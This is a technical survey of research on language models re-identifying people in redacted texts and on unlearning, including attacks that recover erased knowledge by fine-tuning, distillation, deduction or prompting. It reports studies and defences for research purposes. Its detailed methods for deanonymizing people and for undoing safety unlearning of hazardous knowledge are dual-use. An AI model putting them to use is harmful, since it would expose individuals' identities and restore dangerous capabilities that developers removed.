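Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, used a standard tool to mask every name, place, date and other named entity it found in 298 Wikipedia biographies, then had a small language model try to restore each one. They repeated the test on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, masking the passages that human annotators had marked as identifying. The table shows the percentage of masked passages that the model restored word for word, depending on which other documents it could search.

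| Documents available to the receiver | Biographies | Court judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| General background | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| Also the other original texts | 9.6 | 14.3 |
| Also the original of the redacted text | 80.1 | 66.0 |

In the first row, the model still saw the words around each gap, so this row is not a no-message baseline. The background for the judgments was also more specific than the label suggests, because it included three articles that another language model had written about each case.

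In the last row, the receiver could look the answer up in a collection of originals, which contains every masked name. The receiver would still need the redacted text, because the words the editor left in place identify the document.

In a further test, a ranking model read each masked judgment and ordered the 127 possible names. It put the right name in the top ten 28.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for a random order. Filling the gaps first using general background raised this only to 31.5%, a difference of four judgments, while access to the originals raised it to 61.4%.

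Extra reasoning helps most when the receiver has relevant knowledge to reason from. A follow-up, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), filled the gaps in several orders and combined the answers. With general background, a version of Qwen3 4B trained to reason restored 15.3% of passages, compared with 14.5% for the ordinary version. With access to the originals, the figures were 57.2% and 48.7%. The reasoning version took about 25 times as long.

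### What larger models know already

Larger models hold much of this background in their weights. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person who had disclosed their identity on Reddit. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked models to identify the speaker. Without web search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash named the right person in 15–28% of the interviews. The study gives no baseline for guessing without the interview, but it would be close to zero because the models had no list of candidates.

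With web search, the five best set-ups identified 47–48% of the speakers. In nearly half of its correct answers, Kimi K3 searched for the person's name before the name had appeared in any search result, which indicates that the name came from the model itself. When Wen and Li took away the search tool, Kimi K3 still identified 81% of these people, but only 25% of those whose names it had first seen in search results. Blocking the web would therefore have left much of the risk in place.

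The usual way to check a redaction is to count the identifiers it covers, which ignores what a receiver can infer. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied a trained masking model to 144 court judgments. The model hid 99.7% of the direct identifiers but protected only 33% of personal facts such as age, nationality and occupation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could infer the rest from the masked text.

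The missing two thirds probably overstate how much the masked judgments revealed. The score counts every correct inference, including ones a blind guess would get right. Guessing a person's sex, for example, would be right about half the time. Claude may also have read some of the judgments in training, since the court publishes them. Charpentier and Lison warn that this could have inflated their results on the same collection.

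### Removing more of the context

Wen and Li also measured how accuracy changes as an editor removes or alters more of the text. They selected 143 interviews in which at least one of twelve set-ups had identified the speaker, so accuracy before editing is much higher than for all 822 interviews. The table gives the percentage of speakers identified after each kind of edit.

| Edit | Characters changed | Average of twelve set-ups | Kimi K3 with search | GPT-4.1 Mini without search |
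|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1 | 97.2 | 11.2 |
| Named entities masked | 0.42% | 62.0 | 85.3 | 5.6 |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9 | 65.0 | 4.9 |
| Identifying passages redacted | 2.64% | 35.1 | 54.5 | 3.5 |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2 | 56.6 | 5.6 |

After entity masking, at least one set-up still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews. A role, a project and a time span can together identify someone, even when there is no named entity for the tool to mask. For the fourth row, Wen and Li used records of how the attackers had searched to train a small model to find such passages.

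False details gave the lowest average accuracy while changing less than 1% of the characters, and all twelve set-ups failed on 44 interviews. But several of the models that reason before answering detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still gave the right name. False details can also lead a receiver to name an innocent person. In the last column, which depends only on the receiver's own knowledge, the number of people identified fell from 16 to between 5 and 8, depending on the edit.

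### What redaction costs

The details that identify someone are often the ones that make a text worth reading. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measured the trade-off between removing sensitive information and keeping the rest, using 514 student essays, company emails and government emails. It listed 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the originals and marked those that a security policy treats as sensitive. Eleven language models then redacted the texts. Masking removed 36–52% of the sensitive statements and kept 73–85% of the others. GPT-5 mini's rewrites removed 63% of the sensitive statements and kept 57% of the others. A second round of rewriting brought the share removed to 81%, the most of any method, but kept only 38% of the others.

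Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged which statements a reader could still infer. It made few errors on the original texts, but a receiver with more background knowledge could infer more than this judge did.

Masking can also change what the remaining words mean. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs may signal deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but disciplined cost control at a profitable technology company. Once an editor masks the company and the number, the two announcements are identical.

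Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to estimate from earnings call transcripts how likely each company was to suffer a credit downgrade. Its estimates predicted later downgrades better from the original transcripts than from masked ones. This was true even for calls held after the model's training data ended, so the model was not simply remembering the outcomes. When named entities were masked, they attribute 41% of the loss to evidence that disappeared or was replaced by other evidence, and 59% to passages that the model cited in both versions but interpreted differently. A company's name lets the receiver apply what it knows about the company, so masking the name also removes useful knowledge. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Lopez-Lira and colleagues that models can often still identify masked texts, so masking may make predictions worse while providing little protection.

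### Rewriting against a model that guesses

The strongest defences short of making a text unreadable use a model to attack the text during editing. In a method by Staab and colleagues, one model infers personal attributes from the text and points out the clues, and a second rewrites the text to remove them, over several rounds. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to rewrite the text, guess the attributes and judge whether the text is still useful. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that always following the attacker's feedback can ruin a text's usefulness when the method runs on small local models.

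Oh and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on the type of document. With GPT-4.1, Staab's method protected 87% of personal facts in short online posts but only 36% in court judgments. Instructing the same model to redact personal information protected 67% in the judgments. One reason is that Staab's method protects a single person, while the judgments mention four on average. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because the simpler method also protected the chosen person better, by 64% to 45%.

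Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, adapted the method to attackers that search the web. Their system, AURA, works in four steps:

1. A model with web search lists details that could identify this particular speaker, in addition to eight standard attributes such as age and occupation.
2. Staab's loop of guessing and rewriting runs with this list, and AURA masks every passage that the loop changed.
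3. A model proposes several sets of replacements for the masked passages.
4. AURA discards versions that are still too specific and keeps the one from which an attacker can infer least. Usefulness serves only to break ties.

AURA was tested on 53 real interviews from which an earlier attack had apparently identified the speaker. Experts had checked these matches, but the speakers had not confirmed them. The table shows how many speakers three attacking models identified after each kind of edit. The last column shows the share of useful content that survived, measured by pairing facts about the speaker with points made in the interview.

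| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities masked | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Staab's method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, list adapted to the speaker | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The adapted list reduced identifications without a clear loss of useful content, so much of AURA's advantage seems to come from how it selects the details to hide. Li, Wen and Li caution that success against three attackers does not guarantee protection against future models.

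Random word replacement is the only method in the table with a formal guarantee, called differential privacy. For any two possible original words $x$ and $x'$ and any replacement $y$,

$$P(y\mid x)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(y\mid x').$$

A receiver that sees the replacement can therefore change its odds between the two words by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, whatever else it knows. The other methods lack this independence from side information. But the strictest setting in the test was $\varepsilon=10$, which allows a factor of about 22,000 for a single word, and the factors multiply when texts differ in several words. This bound is too loose to explain why the attackers identified nobody at this setting. A simpler explanation is that the replacements left almost none of the text readable.

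### When the receiver is a copy of the sender

None of these studies redacted a message from one model to a copy of itself. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' experiment with invented people, in which the verbalizer answered from its own knowledge whether or not the sender shared that knowledge. The protection redaction can guarantee between copies depends mainly on where the sensitive fact came from.

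If the fact is in the shared weights, like Thatcher's birthplace, the copy has it too, and editing the message can't remove it. Redaction can at most hide from the copy that the fact matters in this case. If the fact was only in the sender's input, like a randomly generated password, the copy can't recover it from its weights, so deleting every mention of it from the message protects it, provided that nothing else in the message depends on it. Many personal facts are harder to classify because they aren't in the copy's weights, but the copy can infer them from the same clues as the sender.

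A copy is also especially good at guessing passages that the sender wrote. With the same instructions, earlier text and settings, it gives every possible passage the same probability as the sender did, so no other receiver with the same information can predict the passage better on average. Suppose the sender has to recommend one of two job candidates and picks the first with 95% probability. If an editor deletes the recommendation and every trace of it, a copy that guesses the first candidate is still right 95% of the time, while a different model that rates the candidates equally is right half the time.

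Redaction can only reduce what the receiver learns from the message, so an engineer has to first measure how accurately the receiver can recover the redacted fact without the message, using any search tools it will have. If this baseline is high, redacting the message can't keep the fact from the receiver. If it is low, the receiver's accuracy with the redacted message shows how much the remaining text reveals.

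Facts invented for the test help distinguish leakage from memory, since neither model can have learned them in training. In a stricter test, the sender gets two inputs that differ only in the sensitive fact, and the resulting messages are redacted in the same way. If both inputs produce the same distribution of redacted messages, with everything else available to the receiver held fixed, the receiver can't learn from a message which input the sender had, however much it already knows. If the distributions differ, a receiver with the right knowledge may be able to tell the inputs apart.

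These tests also have to distinguish a receiver that can't infer the fact from one that declines to state it. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already returned it.

The results apply only to the receiver tested. GPT-4.1 Mini, from 2025, identified 2.8% of the 822 speakers without web search, while the three newer open models identified 15–28%. An engineer who replaces the receiver with a newer model would have to repeat the measurements, even if the redaction method stays the same.

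## Unlearning and the recovery of erased knowledge

Redacting a message can't keep a fact from a model that has already learned it. Unlearning tries to remove the fact from the model itself by changing its weights. An eraser such as LEACE leaves the weights unchanged and edits the hidden state each time the network runs, so the network still computes the concept up to the point of the edit. After unlearning, the changed network itself is passed on to a receiver, which can be a person who prompts it, an engineer who trains it further, or a student model trained on its outputs.

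Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with mutual information. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

Unlearning succeeds when a model's weights no longer carry information about the erased answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights, but after successful unlearning nobody could tell from the weights which year was right. This definition only suits answers that can't be inferred from general knowledge. Nobody can calculate how much information a real network's weights retain about an answer, so researchers try to recover the answer and see how far they succeed.

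### How unlearning methods work

Most methods use a forget set, which contains the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. Gradient-based methods reverse ordinary training on the forget set. Gradient difference (GradDiff), for example, adjusts the weights step by step to lower

$$-L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where each $L$ is the usual loss for predicting the text. The first term makes the model worse at the forget set, and the second protects its other knowledge. Since $L_{\text{forget}}$ has no upper limit, the first term never stops pushing. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a push that fades. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to a forget text, divided by the probability it gave originally. The loss that Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give for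 NPO then simplifies to the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big).$$

Its gradient is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times that of plain gradient ascent. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes less probable.

A second family of unlearning methods redirects internal representations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to move its hidden states on forget texts towards a randomly chosen vector, while keeping its hidden states on retain texts where they were. The later layers then receive noise instead of information about the topic. Circuit Breakers makes the new hidden states on forget texts perpendicular to the old ones. MLP Breaking does the same to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, before they enter the residual stream.

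The third family projects out directions, but it does so differently from LEACE. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, delete directions from the weight update, and the directions they delete are the ones that many texts share. They found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly, because most of the activity behind the first sentence is not specific to France. Their method, CIR, works as follows:

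1. Run the model on the forget set and collect the activations that enter each feed-forward part, together with the gradients that come back to it.
2. Find the average of each and the directions in which they vary most, called the top principal components.
3. Remove the average and these components from every activation and gradient.
4. Compute the weight update from what is left.

Developers can also leave the material out of pretraining, so there is nothing to unlearn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched the training data for terms from a blocklist. Their weaker filter used a classifier in the last stage of training to decide which flagged documents to remove. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens,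 so a document with one medical sentence could stay in the data without teaching the model to write that sentence.

Data filters miss some unwanted documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the unwanted material in training but confined it to one part of the network. Texts labelled as unwanted updated only a reserved set of neurons and attention heads. Texts labelled as safe passed through the network with that set switched off, and unlabelled texts updated the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Unwanted texts that the labels missed had still mostly updated the reserved part, so this deletion removed much of what the model had learned from them.

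### The relearning test

A model that answers wrongly after unlearning may still store the right answer. To test for this, Deeb and Roger collect facts that the model has learned and that nobody could infer from one another, and split them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They unlearn both groups, train the model briefly on $T$ alone, and then test it on $V$. If the correct answers for $V$ return, the weights must still have stored them after unlearning, because $T$ neither contains nor implies them.

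A toy model shows how training on one fact can bring back another. Let the answer to question $i$ be $g\,w_i$, where the weights $w_1=3$ and $w_2=-2$ store two facts and the gate $g$ is 1. An unlearning method can make both answers 0 by setting $g$ to 0, which leaves $w_1$ and $w_2$ intact. If an attacker then trains the model on the first answer, gradient descent begins by raising $g$, since changing $w_1$ has no effect while $g$ is 0. With small steps, the first answer returns to 3 when $g$ reaches about 0.95, which also brings the second answer back to about $-1.9$. If unlearning had instead set $w_1$ and $w_2$ to 0 and left $g$ at 1, both answers would also be 0, but the same training would not restore the second one.

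Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, answers to general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, and answers to questions from WMDP, which uses relatively harmless facts as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. There were 628 questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They used plain text to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model.

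After retraining, the unlearned models' accuracy on $V$ was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This ratio includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% and guessing gives 25%, a model with no knowledge would have a ratio of 42%, and a ratio of 88% would mean that about 79% of the accuracy above guessing came back. Retraining also recovered the dates after an RMU edit so strong that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%.

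Invented birthdays served as a control. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% on $V$ after training on $T$, so it learned little or nothing about $V$ from $T$. When the model had first learned the birthdays through fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), GradDiff and training on wrong answers left a ratio below 35%, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Benchmarks that insert facts and then remove them may therefore make a method look more thorough than it is.

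A failed attack does not prove that the knowledge was removed either. In the toy model, a method could give each fact its own gate, so that reopening one would not open the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case of this kind, a model that hid some people's birthdays but still gave other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

### Why some edits come undone

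Sondej and Yang link the reversal of unlearning to collateral damage. In 50 unlearning runs on Llama 3.1 8B, they recorded accuracy on the forgotten questions when the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%. A later fine-tuning attack restored accuracy to that level at most, so it could reverse only the forgetting that happened after the damage began. Their explanation is that training on an attacker's texts repairs the general representations that crude unlearning breaks, because those texts also contain them.

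Xiao and colleagues describe the same effect direction by direction. If the model's activations on the forget set have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along principal component $k$, a simplified linear analysis gives the share of the unlearning edit that an attacker reverses in $t$ steps:

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t),$$

where $c$ is a constant. An attack that reverses 90% of the edit along one direction reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The formula has almost the same form as the one for how a student recovers a teacher's steering vector. Ordinary unlearning mostly edits the high-variance directions, where reversal is fast.

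Their own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the high-variance directions from the representations before computing the unlearning loss. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's percentage accuracy on the held-out questions before and after training on the other facts. Random guessing among four options gives 25%.

| Method | WMDP, cybersecurity | WMDP, biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
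| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The methods in the last two rows also did far less damage to the model's general performance. Unlearning cybersecurity with RMU lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1 to 52.8, while combining CIR and MCU lowered it only to 64.7. Part of the increase in the fourth row needs no recovered knowledge, because accuracy started below the 25% expected from guessing. To check whether the choice of directions mattered, Xiao and colleagues removed 32 middle-ranking or 32 random directions instead of the top ones. Accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack was then about 37%, as it was without MCU.

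By this test, the best combination leaves little for the attacker to recover. But the formula concerns the speed of recovery, and an edit along low-variance directions would resist a short attack whether it had destroyed the facts or only made them slow to retrieve. The result is therefore weaker evidence of removal than the table suggests.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) extended this approach to three models and five datasets, fine-tuning each unlearned model on related examples that did not overlap with the test. In all 15 combinations, their method reduced the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods did. The older methods achieved very little, which inflates these ratios. Tendencies were harder to remove than facts. For harmful answers about animal abuse, only about a 13% reduction per token survived the fine-tuning. Sondej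 and colleagues point out that this compounds to a factor of about 1,000 over a 50-token answer, but that factor applies to one exact wording, and a harmful answer can take many forms.

Accuracy on forgotten questions can rise after an attack for reasons other than recovered knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the unlearning methods that looked best before an attack showed the most recovery after it, but it also found a case where the recovery was misleading. Gradient ascent had badly damaged Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The attack raised accuracy on the forgotten questions by 17 points, but accuracy on general questions also rose from 26% to 55%, so much of the apparent recovery was general repair. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part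 of WMDP, so an attack can raise the score by restoring a model's ability to guess.

### How well filtering holds up

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had filtered certain biology text, then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers, one of those later methods, but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the missing biology.

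Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed medical tokens from the training data, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

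Shilov and colleagues compared the approaches by trying to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. They measured how many tokens of biology text the model then needed to match an ordinary model at biology. It needed 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 to 92 million after filtering, depending on the filter's strictness, and 92 million after the reserved weights were deleted.

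In all these experiments, the attacker's text covers the missing subject, so it can teach the model the material being tested. Eventual success therefore does not show that any knowledge had survived, although it does with Deeb and Roger's independent facts. The evidence comes from comparing how much text models need, since a model that needs seven times as much as another started with much less knowledge of the subject.

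### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh student

Filtering requires labels for the whole pretraining set and a new training run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that needs less labelling and training. They first tested whether perfect behaviour after unlearning would be enough to remove the knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and an oracle model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. A student with random initial weights also learned to copy the oracle.

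All three models were then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the other two, while the random student learned it at about the oracle's speed. The same happened when the task was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. This matches the toy model, where two sets of weights gave the same answers but only one still stored the facts.

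Lee and colleagues next replaced the oracle with teachers that had undergone unlearning. They used GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget texts. Random students of these teachers relearned more slowly than the teachers themselves, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher still answered 6.8% of the forgotten problems correctly, compared with 1.3% under MaxEnt. RMU had also done more damage to addition and subtraction.

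In subliminal learning, by contrast, a shared start helps a trait pass from teacher to student, as the shared-start theorem suggests. The two findings are compatible because the starting weights play different roles. The owl-loving teacher has a trait that the student lacks, and the shared weights act as a key, as in the XOR example. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the student already has the knowledge and the teacher lacks it, so the student's weights act as a store. The oracle had never seen Korean and could not have passed it on, so the fast relearner's advantage came from its own starting weights. A blank student has neither the key nor the store. In the notation used for side information, the store contributes to $I(Z;K)$ and the key to $I(Z;M\mid K)$.

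It is less certain what the store contains. The attack itself teaches Korean, so the formerly bilingual model may have kept only useful features, such as information about how Korean words divide into tokens, rather than Korean as a whole. Repeating the experiment with independent facts, and testing only those the attacker did not train on, would distinguish between these possibilities.

Starting the student from scratch also doesn't guarantee that it won't pick up the suppressed knowledge. An unlearned teacher still has that knowledge in its weights, and its outputs could carry traces of it. Tang and colleagues showed that traits can pass between models that don't share an initialization, most reliably when the student sees the teacher's full next-token probabilities, as Lee and colleagues' students do. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used these probabilities to pass on part of a skill. The teacher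 had learned to answer certain inputs with four particular numbers, and the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated, filtered text. The student's answers then explained 38% of the variation in the correct numbers, compared with 92% for the teacher's. A student that saw only sampled tokens explained none. But these students were already capable language models, and Lee and colleagues' were not. Some of Lee and colleagues' students resisted relearning almost as well as models trained on filtered data, which suggests that little leaked, at least in small models.

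Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partly randomised one. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's weights to

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, and then trains the student to copy the unlearned model. With $\alpha=0$ the student keeps all its weights, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ it starts afresh. A higher $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more training to repair the student. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data for 60–80% of the computation, with labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

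UNDO's results were less convincing on Gemma 2 2B, which Lee and colleagues had not trained themselves. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP questions but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

### Deducing a removed fact

The relearning test needs facts that do not imply one another, but much real knowledge is connected. Suppose an engineer removes from a model the fact that Ann is Ben's mother. If the weights still encode that Ben's father is Carl and that Carl's wife is Ann, the model can infer without retraining that Ann is probably Ben's mother. Naming the subject of a redacted biography takes the same kind of inference, but the clues are in the text instead of the weights.

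*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this into a requirement. Let $F$ be the facts that the model knew, $D$ the facts that unlearning deleted, and $R$ a set of rules such as "a father's wife is the mother". A fact is deeply unlearned only if nobody can derive it from $F\setminus D$ with the rules in $R$. In the example, the engineer must also delete either who Ben's father is or who Carl's wife is, and so lose a fact that may have been worth keeping. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore treats the task as a search backwards from the target fact for premises to delete. The requirement also depends on the rules, and real deductions often make an answer likely but not certain. For example, Carl's wife could be Ben's stepmother.

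*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests whether erased knowledge can be recovered by extracting related facts from the unlearned model and giving them to a stronger language model to see whether it can infer the target. The stronger model may already encode the target, so a test like this needs a baseline in which that model receives none of the extracted facts.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with questions that require a chain of facts. Three recovery methods each recovered answers to both kinds. Across five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, answers to the chained questions were often easier to recover. The paper's explanation is that unlearning mostly blocks the direct route to a fact and leaves the relations around it intact. An evaluation that asks only direct questions can therefore miss much of the information the model can still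 produce.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A prompt can restore an unlearned model's answers by supplying the missing information or by drawing out knowledge that is still in the weights, and only the second is evidence about the weights. Sondej and colleagues put five example questions with answers into the prompt, none of them from the test. On biology questions, Llama 3.1 8B then scored 0.517 without unlearning, 0.511 after NPO and 0.294 after RMU. Since the examples did not supply the tested answers, NPO had left almost all of the knowledge in place. After RepSelect the score was 0.001, far below guessing, probably because the model had stopped giving valid answers. The fine-tuning attack is therefore better evidence about that method.

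The prompt can also contain the answer. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that this defeats even exact unlearning, which leaves a model as if it had never seen the material. O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts. Their filtered models lacked the relevant knowledge but did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

Removing knowledge from the weights can't prevent this, because the answer is in the message. In the chain rule for side information, unlearning reduces $I(Z;K)$, the information the receiver already has. A model that can answer questions about an unfamiliar passage can do so with this one too. An edit could at most make the model fail to use such passages. Circuit Breakers had that effect on the filtered models, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

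*UnUnlearning* concludes that developers also need to filter what reaches the model while people are using it. Only those who control access to the model can do this. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a provider could use the effect by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only when serving trusted users.
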